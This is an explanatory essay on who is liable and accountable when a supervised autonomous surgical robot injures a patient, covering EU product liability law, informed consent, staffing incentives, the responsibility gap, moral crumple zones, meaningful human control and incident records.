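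### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

EU law makes claims against manufacturers easier. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985 and explicitly treats software as a product. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected the original date of 9 December, which would have left products launched that day under neither law.

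Robots already in hospitals generally stay under the old law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update can bring an older product under the new law. Where safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance or purpose in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee and creates or increases a hazard. An update that let a robot cut without continuous supervision might qualify, but a routine bug fix should not.

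If the hypothetical operation took place in the EU with a new robot, the patient would have to prove that the robot was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. They would not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A robot is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must also consider the robot's reasonably foreseeable use and whether it can keep learning after sale.

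The patient's first difficulty is getting evidence. Once the patient presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and the robot's logs. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present technical evidence in an understandable form, which matters when the evidence is millions of lines of sensor data.

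A court must presume that the robot was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the robot did not meet relevant safety requirements, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury. A tool that leaves its approved path and cuts an artery looks like an obvious malfunction. If the patient establishes a defect and the injury is typical of it, the court must also presume that the defect caused the injury.

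Those presumptions help less when a robot chooses its own movements and makes a bad choice. But the court must also presume a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the point in question is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with evidence that the surgeon entered the wrong plan.

Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability for a defective robot does not fall when a third party also contributed to the damage. The patient could therefore recover the full loss from the manufacturer despite the surgeon's slow reaction, and the manufacturer could then seek a contribution from the hospital if national law allows. In a US state where each defendant pays only its own share, the same patient might have to collect from three parties.

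The manufacturer's best defence is that the robot was not defective. It could argue that the robot was safe when it had its own supervisor, as the instructions required, and that the hospital misused it. The patient could reply that this misuse was foreseeable, because hospitals under financial pressure would assign one supervisor to several robots. A clear instruction to use one supervisor per robot would help the manufacturer, but its defence would be much stronger if the robot also could not cut while its supervisor was logged in to another.

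A manufacturer also remains responsible after the sale for software it still controls. It can normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the product reached the market, but that defence fails if the defect came from its own update or from the lack of an update needed for safety. If the company knew from other hospitals that its robot strayed near arteries and did not fix the software, it could not rely on this defence.

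Patients have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Claims generally expire ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. Patients may therefore need a robot's logs long after the six months for which the AI Act requires them to be kept.

All 27 member states had to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. They generally cannot give patients more or less protection than it provides. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive* reports that Hungary adopted its legislation in December 2025. In Germany, the governing coalition announced in *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) that the Bundestag had passed the law in October. The German law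 covers software and AI systems from 9 December, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026).

Austria was late in implementing the directive. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) records that its justice ministry published a draft only on 23 October and that the government had not submitted a bill after the consultation closed in November. A directive does not normally give a patient rights against a private company until national law implements it, so an Austrian patient might have to rely on the old rules until then. Courts may also interpret the presumptions differently. Faegre Drinker reports that the European Justice Forum, a business group, has asked the European Commission for guidance on them.

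The directive does not cover a surgeon's negligence or a hospital's staffing decisions. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people bring fault-based claims over AI by giving them access to evidence and, in some cases, a presumption of causation. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, so a patient suing a hospital still depends on national rules of negligence and evidence. EU law gives patients substantial help in suing the robot's manufacturer but no new help in suing a hospital that assigned one supervisor to watch two rooms.

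### Informed consent

The patient may have a separate claim if nobody explained that the surgeon would be watching two rooms. In the United States, the patient generally has to prove that the surgeon failed to disclose something important, that the patient (or, in many states, a reasonable patient) would have refused if properly told, and that the undisclosed risk caused the injury. Some states judge what is important by what a reasonable patient would want to know, and others by what a reasonable doctor would disclose.

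*Robotic Surgery and its Legal Implications* (Oswalt, 2025) identifies informed consent as one of the main legal concerns about surgical robots. Patients alleged a lack of it in 14 of the 45 cases from 2014 to 2021 that De Ravin and colleagues found. The 2026 review links these claims to surgeons who did not disclose their inexperience with the robot, but it acknowledges that it has no details of the individual cases. Even without those details, it is sensible to recommend, as the review does, that surgeons tell patients how often they have performed the particular procedure with the robot and how far along the learning curve they are.

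When a robot will operate under supervision, the surgeon should also explain which steps it performs by itself and whether the surgeon will be responsible for anyone else at the time. The Vanderbilt interviews suggest that a reasonable patient would consider the surgeon's whereabouts important, but they do not show how many patients would refuse an operation with a shared supervisor. In the invented case, telling the patient that "the surgeon will be present throughout" would have been true but misleading, even though the surgeon was in the room.

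A signed consent form would not protect the hospital from a negligence claim, because a patient who accepts the risk that a robot may cut an artery does not accept careless supervision. Consent also gives weak protection when patients have no real alternative. If every nearby hospital shares supervisors, the patient can only accept the arrangement or go without the operation.

### Which rule would lead hospitals to staff safely?

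Liability compensates patients, and it can also discourage unsafe staffing, depending on who pays. Suppose giving each robot its own supervisor costs a hospital an extra $400 per operation, and sharing a supervisor raises the rate of injuries that each cause $1 million of harm from 1 to 2 in every 1,000 operations. Sharing then saves $400 per operation but causes an average of $1,000 of extra harm.

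The table shows how much of that $1,000 the hospital would bear under different rules. It assumes that every injured patient is compensated except where stated, and that the hospital cares only about money.

| Who pays | Extra cost to the hospital of sharing | Cheaper for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| The surgeon | $0 | Share |
| The manufacturer | $0 | Share |
| Surgeon and others 80%, hospital 20% | $200 | Share |
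| The hospital, but only 30% of patients recover | $300 | Share |
| The hospital | $1,000 | One supervisor each |
| A no-fault fund with a flat fee | $0 | Share |
| A no-fault fund that charges hospitals for their own injuries | $1,000 | One supervisor each |

The hospital has a financial reason to pay for separate supervisors only if it bears more than 40% of the cost of the extra harm caused by sharing them. The figures are invented, and nobody has measured how much sharing supervisors would raise the injury rate. But they show why a hospital can make an unsafe choice even when every injured patient receives full compensation.

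Making the surgeon pay gives surgeons a reason to stay attentive and to object to unsafe assignments. It works badly if the hospital can replace anyone who objects. It also holds surgeons responsible for lapses that attention research suggests they cannot fully control, and malpractice insurance weakens the incentive further. Surgeon liability makes most sense for choices surgeons control, such as whether to approve a plan or pause one robot while helping another patient.

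Holding the manufacturer liable does more to improve the robot. The company can make the tool slow down near arteries and can learn from failures at every hospital that uses the robot. It can also specify a supervision ratio and enforce it in software. However, if the manufacturer always pays, hospitals have less reason to provide enough supervisors. Letting the manufacturer recover part of the cost from a hospital that ignored its instructions would help restore that incentive.

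Liability for staffing should fall mainly on the hospital, which has the most control over it. One objection is that many injured patients never make a successful claim, which weakens the hospital's incentive, as the 30% row shows. Another is that full liability might deter hospitals from using robots where patients have no surgeon nearby. This second objection is weaker where a robot clearly helps, because its benefits would usually justify the cost of supervising it properly, and stronger where no additional supervisor is available at any price.

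No-fault funds would help with the first objection. New Zealand's public accident scheme compensates many patients injured by treatment without requiring proof of negligence, and in return bars most lawsuits for compensation. The patient in the invented case would not have to prove that an attentive surgeon would have stopped within 3 seconds. More patients would probably receive compensation and legal costs would probably be lower, although such schemes may pay less than a successful lawsuit.

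The new EU directive lets countries use national compensation schemes as a last resort, when no company can be held liable for a defective product or the liable companies are insolvent. A country that wanted to compensate every patient injured by a supervised robot would have to create a broader scheme under its own law.

How a fund raises its money matters as much as whom it compensates. A flat fee per robot would charge careful and careless hospitals the same amount. Charging hospitals for their own injuries would restore the incentive to be careful, but a small hospital might go years without a serious injury and then have one by chance. Even under the unsafe arrangement, with 2 injuries per 1,000 operations, a hospital that performs 200 operations a year has about a 67% chance of having no injuries in a given year. A fund could address this by basing part of its charge on the supervision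 ratio and on how quickly supervisors respond in unannounced drills.

A fund would also need access to the robot's logs and the hospital's rota. Without them, it could promptly pay the patient in the hypothetical case but never discover that the surgeon had been watching another room.

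## Accountability: who must answer for the outcome

Accountability is the duty to explain one's decisions and actions and to answer for them. Paying compensation does not fulfil this duty, because a patient could receive $1 million for a severed artery and never learn why the robot cut it.

Accountability, liability and blame can fall on different parties. Suppose a technician knocks the tracking marker on a patient's spine after registration, notices the mistake and keeps quiet. The robot then drills into a nerve. The technician is to blame for staying silent. The hospital is liable as the technician's employer. The surgeon had no reason to suspect a problem but is still accountable to the patient, and must find out what happened, explain it and say what the team will do differently.

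In *Legal, regulatory, and ethical frameworks for development of standards in artificial intelligence*, O'Sullivan, Nevejans and colleagues (2019) similarly divide responsibility into accountability, liability and culpability. They point out that a robot cannot understand blame or sanctions, and expect culpability to stay with a human operator for now. That is easy to accept when a person made an obvious mistake, as the technician did, but harder when the robot did something that nobody chose or expected.

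### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that in such cases there may be nobody to hold responsible. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. A machine that learns can act in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could predict or control.
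3. For some of that machine's actions, therefore, it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

An ordinary product comes with instructions, so the user knows what to expect and it is clear who is responsible for harm. If a candle burns down a house during normal use, the user is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. No manual can list everything a learning machine will do. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns to gallop because it saves battery power, and then injures a child. The owner did not tell it to gallop, and the manufacturer did not program it to. Matthias also thinks society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

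The premise that responsibility requires control is convincing if responsibility means blame. But Matthias also counts people as responsible if they should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs, which is closer to accountability. In ordinary surgery, a surgeon can be accountable without being to blame. For example, if a patient bleeds from an artery in an unusual position that no scan had shown, the surgeon is not at fault but still has to explain the bleeding to the family.

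Nobody can interrupt a movement that lasts a tenth of a second, but people may have had control earlier. The surgeon chose to use the robot, the hospital decided who would watch it, and the manufacturer decided it was ready to sell. Each can answer for the decision they made.

Whether anyone can predict what a robot will do depends on how it works. A surgeon can inspect the whole path of a bone-milling robot before it starts, so the premise that nobody can predict the machine is false for that robot. The premise is more plausible for a neural network, because engineers cannot tell from its internal numbers what it has learned. They can still test the network, provided the version they test is the one that operates. Matthias's argument is therefore strongest for a machine that keeps learning while in use. The experimental kidney robot partly resembles such a machine, because its network is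 trained for each patient's kidney. Engineers can test the training method on many kidneys but have little time to test each new network.

A hospital can foresee the risk of an error even if it cannot predict when the error will happen. If tests show that a robot makes a dangerous cut in one operation out of 200, a hospital planning 500 operations has about a 92% chance of at least one such cut, though nobody knows which patient it will injure. Matthias rejects statistics as an answer because they do not guarantee against any particular error. That is true, but surgeons routinely answer for risks they know only as percentages, and a hospital with no plan for the dangerous cut could not claim to be surprised by it.

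Matthias considers having an expert check everything the machine does, but rejects this remedy for his example of a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas, because the machine is meant for places with no expert. This objection does not apply to today's surgical robots, which have an expert in the room, but it would apply if hospitals began using robots to manage without one. Matthias adds that supervision fails when a machine has information the supervisor lacks or acts too fast to control. The kidney robot's estimate of a hidden tumour is an example of the first problem, and a very fast eye-surgery robot would be an example of the second.

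In *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation*, Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues (2022) argue that people still choose the robot's strategy, position the patient and enter the settings. According to a figure they cite, wrong configuration or settings cause nearly 43% of equipment failures in surgery. Many apparent machine failures therefore have a human cause, but this does not settle who must answer for the rest, some of which may have been impossible to foresee.

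The argument therefore succeeds in a limited form. Some injuries may have nobody to blame, as already happens with accidents, and Matthias notes that society shares the cost of those through taxes and insurance. But somebody may still have to explain the injury, and a hospital can decide before the operation who that will be.

### The moral crumple zone

In practice, people may blame someone too readily. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how the nearest human can be blamed for a system they could barely control, which protects the technology's reputation. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which takes the force of a crash to protect the driver.

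One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot raised the nose, which made the aircraft stall. The nose eventually rose so far that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again.

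News reports focused on the pilots' errors and mentioned only further down that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced those on this aircraft. Elish adds that regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By a similar standard, a surgical robot that sounded an alarm 3 seconds before reaching an artery would count as working correctly, even if few surgeons could respond in time.

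The same pattern appeared after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Two months later, a preliminary federal report described how the software had misidentified the pedestrian and noted that the car's automatic braking was off.

Elish does not argue that the pilots or the safety driver made no mistakes. Her cases show how blame can concentrate on one person, but she chose them to illustrate the idea, so they cannot show how often this happens. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while indicating to the technician that it had not delivered the dose. The press blamed the computer. The technician had no way of knowing that anything was wrong, and investigators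 had already spent months on the causes by the time the accidents became public.

The comparison suggests that a supervising surgeon is most at risk just after a well-publicised injury, especially if the screen showed a sign of trouble. A hospital can reduce that risk by waiting to announce a cause until someone has examined the robot's records.

### Should a named surgeon always answer?

The Hamlyn Symposium's *The role and risks of AI in the future of surgical robotics* lists four parties that might take responsibility for an error: the surgeon, the hospital, the software developers and the hardware manufacturers. Even with four candidates, a patient can find that none of them accepts responsibility. Suppose a robot injures a nerve because of a bad registration. The manufacturer could say that the robot followed its registration accurately, the hospital that the surgeon approved the registration,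 and the surgeon that the screen looked normal. All of these answers could be true and still leave the patient without an explanation.

A strong reason to make one named surgeon answer for every outcome is that the surgeon is usually the person the patient has met and trusted, and most patients expect that person to be in the room. The surgeon also chose to use the robot. Elish notes a similar rule in aviation, where US regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft.

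Choosing to use the robot makes the surgeon answerable for whether it suited the patient and whether the surgeon discussed the alternatives with the patient, but not for a software fault that the manufacturer had not disclosed. Some surgeons also have little choice, because the hospital has bought the robot, set the rota and scheduled the operation.

Both views can be right if the surgeon has to explain the outcome without automatically taking the blame for it. To explain it, the surgeon needs the facts, and a surgeon with no right to see the robot's logs can do little more than apologise. Hospitals' purchase contracts could require manufacturers to explain a failure to the surgeon and the patient by a fixed deadline.

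### Whom the public holds responsible

The iRobotSurgeon survey measured public opinion using five invented cases in which a patient was harmed. Respondents chose whether the surgeon, the manufacturer, the hospital or another party was most responsible. *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* (2022) reports 2,191 completed surveys from 78 countries, collected during 2020.

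| What happened | Most common answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A surgeon operating remotely could not stop bleeding from a cut vessel | The remote surgeon | 67.6% |
| A robotic telescope gave the surgeon wrong information about a vessel | Manufacturer | 69.6% |
| A robot misplaced a spinal screw that the surgeon had planned correctly | Manufacturer | 63.4% |
| A robot replaced a hip as planned, but the patient's pain got worse | Surgeon | 45.6% |
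| A robot performed a cancer operation it had devised and could not manage a complication | Manufacturer | 36.7% |

In the spinal screw case, which is the closest to supervised autonomy, the surgeon was supervising the robot and an investigation found that the surgeon had programmed it correctly. The survey's totals imply that about 24% of respondents still held the surgeon most responsible. In the cancer case, 33.4% chose the surgeon and 23.3% the hospital, so opinion was split almost evenly between the surgeon and the manufacturer.

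These results support the moral crumple zone less strongly than the paper claims. According to the paper, respondents blamed surgeons who had played little or no part in the decisions. But in the hip case, the surgeon recommended the operation and the robot carried it out successfully, so it was reasonable to question the recommendation. In the cancer case, the surgeon referred the patient to the robot. The cases also differ in the type of harm and in whether anything malfunctioned, so they do not isolate the effect of autonomy.

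The sample does not represent any country's public. The researchers recruited some people through collaborators' social networks and paid others $1 each through an online marketplace. Healthcare workers blamed surgeons slightly more and manufacturers slightly less than other respondents did, but past surgery, sex, age, education and occupation together explained less than 3% of the variation in answers.

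The survey also bears on the responsibility gap. Respondents who chose "another party" could write a comment, and 308 of the 10,955 answers (2.8%) stated that nobody was responsible. The share who thought so may be higher, because the survey did not offer that option. Still, most respondents named someone, even for a robot that made every decision.

### Meaningful human control

Philosophers have tried to specify how much control a person needs before it is fair to hold them responsible for what a machine does. The idea of meaningful human control came from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners objected that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a light comes on is technically involved but controls nothing important.

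Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two necessary conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing.** It is always possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system.

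Suppose a patient's leg shifts while a robot is milling the bone. The surgeon's overriding reason is to avoid injuring the patient, and the robot tracks that reason if it detects the shift and pauses. If it continues along its old path, it fails to track the reason, even with a surgeon standing beside it. Tracking can therefore improve when the robot takes over a safety check from a person.

Tracing responsibility takes more than finding a name on a form because, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out, people lack meaningful control if they cannot appreciate what the system can do. If the manufacturer never told the surgeon that the robot could not detect a moving leg, the search for who is responsible should not end with the surgeon who approved the plan. It should continue to the people who knew about the limitation and sold the robot without a warning. A moral crumple zone occurs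 when the search stops too early, at the person nearest the accident.

The conditions are hard to apply as a test because they do not specify how many relevant facts a robot must respond to. Tracing can also lead to an engineer the patient will never meet, so it does not replace the surgeon's duty to explain.

*Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues, 2019) makes the idea more practical by listing what the surgeon must be able to do at each level of autonomy. It uses the version of the scale that starts at level 0.

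| Level | What the robot does | What meaningful control requires of the surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Follows the surgeon's hand, scaling movements and removing tremor | Check that the movement matches the intention, and correct it if not |
| 1 | Restricts or corrects the surgeon's movements | Have the time and information to override the correction |
| 2 | Performs a task the surgeon has chosen | Monitor it without touching the controls, and intervene promptly |
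| 3 | Generates a strategy for the task | Understand the strategy, compare it with alternatives and decide in time |

Ficuciello and colleagues stress that a robot's level of autonomy alone does not determine how much supervision it needs. At level 1, a surgeon should check a no-go region more often if the robot learned where to place it than if the surgeon drew it. At level 2, suturing bowel needs closer attention than milling bone, because soft tissue is less predictable.

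They also identify a conflict in microsurgery. Automating the joining of tiny vessels could let less experienced surgeons offer operations that few surgeons can now perform. But if only a highly experienced microsurgeon can recognise a bad stitch in time, the less experienced surgeons could not supervise the robot properly. Training might solve this, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

On their account, a surgeon who neglected these duties may be responsible for harm that more careful supervision would have prevented. A surgeon who fulfilled them can rebut the accusation, and responsibility may pass to someone else. This is fair only if surgeons can fulfil the duties. A rule meant to ensure human control by requiring surgeons to notice every fault during a long, uneventful operation would demand more attention than people can sustain, and would create a moral crumple zone.

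In some emergencies, even a short wait for approval could harm the patient. Ficuciello and colleagues suggest that a robot might one day treat a bleeding aneurysm (a burst bulge in an artery) without the surgeon being able to veto it, and they describe this as giving up meaningful human control. But under the tracking and tracing conditions, people could still have meaningful control without a last-second veto if they had decided beforehand when the robot may act and had tested that it responds to the right facts.

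### A record of who had control

After a failure, people expect an account of what happened, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that complex technology makes responsibility harder to assign. O'Sullivan and colleagues call for a live and complete record of events during autonomous surgery, so that a qualified person can review anything unintended. For the invented kidney operation in which one surgeon was watching two robots, a useful record might look like this:

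| Time | Who had control | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10:14:02 | Robot | The surgeon turned to the second patient's screen |
| 10:14:03 | Robot | The tool left its approved path, and no alarm sounded |
| 10:14:06 | Robot | The tool cut the artery |
| 10:14:08 | Nobody | The surgeon stopped the robot |
| 10:19:00 | Surgeon | The surgeon reached the artery by hand |

The record of who is in control needs an entry for "nobody" because stopping a robot does not put a surgeon in control. In this case, nobody controlled the bleeding for nearly five minutes. A log that switched straight from "robot" to "surgeon" would hide the most dangerous part of the operation and make the surgeon look responsible for it.

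The robot's log and the video of the room also need synchronised clocks. If the video clock ran two seconds fast, the surgeon would appear to turn away at 10:14:04, after the tool had left its path. The surgeon would then seem to have ignored a visible fault, even though the tool was still on its path when the surgeon turned away.

A registration error may not show up in even a perfectly timed log, just as it may not show up on the robot's screen. The hospital should therefore keep the original X-rays and the result of any independent landmark check. The record should describe the software as thoroughly as it does the surgeon, including the software's version, inputs and any warnings it suppressed. If a log had detailed eye-tracking data but only one line about the software, it would be much easier to find fault with the surgeon than with the software.

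O'Sullivan and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a remote surgeon loses the connection and the robot continues operating on its own to save the patient. The surgeon is responsible until the switch, but it is unclear who is responsible afterwards. The record should at least show whether a person or the software triggered the switch, and who approved that arrangement before surgery.

### Reporting incidents

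Records help explain individual injuries, and pooled reports can also reveal patterns. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues want a standard reporting system that covers near misses as well as injuries. They argue that staff under-report harmless malfunctions, partly because reporting takes effort and partly because staff fear liability. The paper too broadly describes reporting to the FDA's database as voluntary. US rules require manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries.

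Incident reports about autonomous surgical robots should state which mode the robot was in, and hospitals should record the hours spent in each mode. Suppose a group of robots causes 12 injuries in 2,000 hours of autonomous cutting and 30 injuries in 10,000 hours under surgeons' manual control. Autonomous cutting caused fewer injuries, but its injury rate was twice as high, at 6 per 1,000 hours compared with 3. Harder operations might explain the difference, but without the mode and the hours, nobody would know there was a difference to investigate.

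Recording only the control mode at the moment of injury can be misleading. If a robot hands over a bleeding patient and the surgeon cannot save the kidney, a simple form would show that the injury happened under manual control. The incident report should include the last change of control and the reason for it.

### A named supervisor for each function

In *The robotic PIANO*, Marano, Barone and colleagues (2026) recommend declaring, for each automated function, a handover plan, an accountable supervisor, the conditions in which the function may run, its uncertainty, the ways it can fail and who may override it. They have not yet tested this framework, which draws on research into surgeon-controlled robots as well as autonomous ones.

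For the kidney robot, a declaration might allow cutting only while the camera has a clear view of the kidney. It could name Dr Smith as the supervisor, require the robot to withdraw its tool if the view is blocked, and give Dr Smith one minute to take over by hand. If Dr Smith had to leave, the robot would stop until another named surgeon accepted the role.

This would have exposed the problem with the two-room rota before anyone was hurt, because Dr Smith's name would have appeared on two declarations for the same ten minutes, each with a commitment to respond within one minute. However, naming someone is only useful if that person has agreed to the role and has the authority and time to perform it. Otherwise, naming them only decides in advance who will take the blame.

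### Dividing duties in advance

Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues propose a broader set of standard terms called Robo-Terms. They based these on Incoterms, the rules that international traders use to divide responsibility for goods. Under the "free on board" rule, for example, the risk of loss passes from the seller to the buyer once the goods are on the ship. Robo-Terms would similarly set out the duties of the manufacturer, the hospital and the surgical team at each stage of a robot's use.

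They pair this with a Robot Impact Assessment, in which the people involved describe the robot and its setting, identify the relevant laws and risks, and decide how to reduce each risk and who will do it. The assessment should come first, because people need to identify a duty before they can assign it. It might show, for example, that the manufacturer expects the hospital to check the registration after a patient moves, while the hospital expects the robot to detect the movement.

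Standard terms would expose such gaps and save each hospital from negotiating its own terms. But a shipment usually passes from seller to buyer once, while control in an operation can pass back and forth many times, as it does whenever the kidney robot waits for a person to check its new plan. Some duties also overlap: the manufacturer has to make a registration error detectable, and the surgeon has to look for it. Assigning the whole duty to one of them would give the other less reason to act.

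The patient does not sign the agreement between the manufacturer and the hospital. The agreement can settle who investigates a failure or repays whom, but it should not limit whom the patient can ask for an explanation. It may also divide responsibility unfairly, since a manufacturer with a popular robot could insist on terms that make the surgeon responsible for every error during supervised cutting.

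Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues accept that Robo-Terms need more work and the agreement of everyone involved. The terms could usefully also require evidence that each party can perform the duties it accepts. A strict reading of the AI Act would require similar evidence from a manufacturer that relies on surgeons to catch registration errors.
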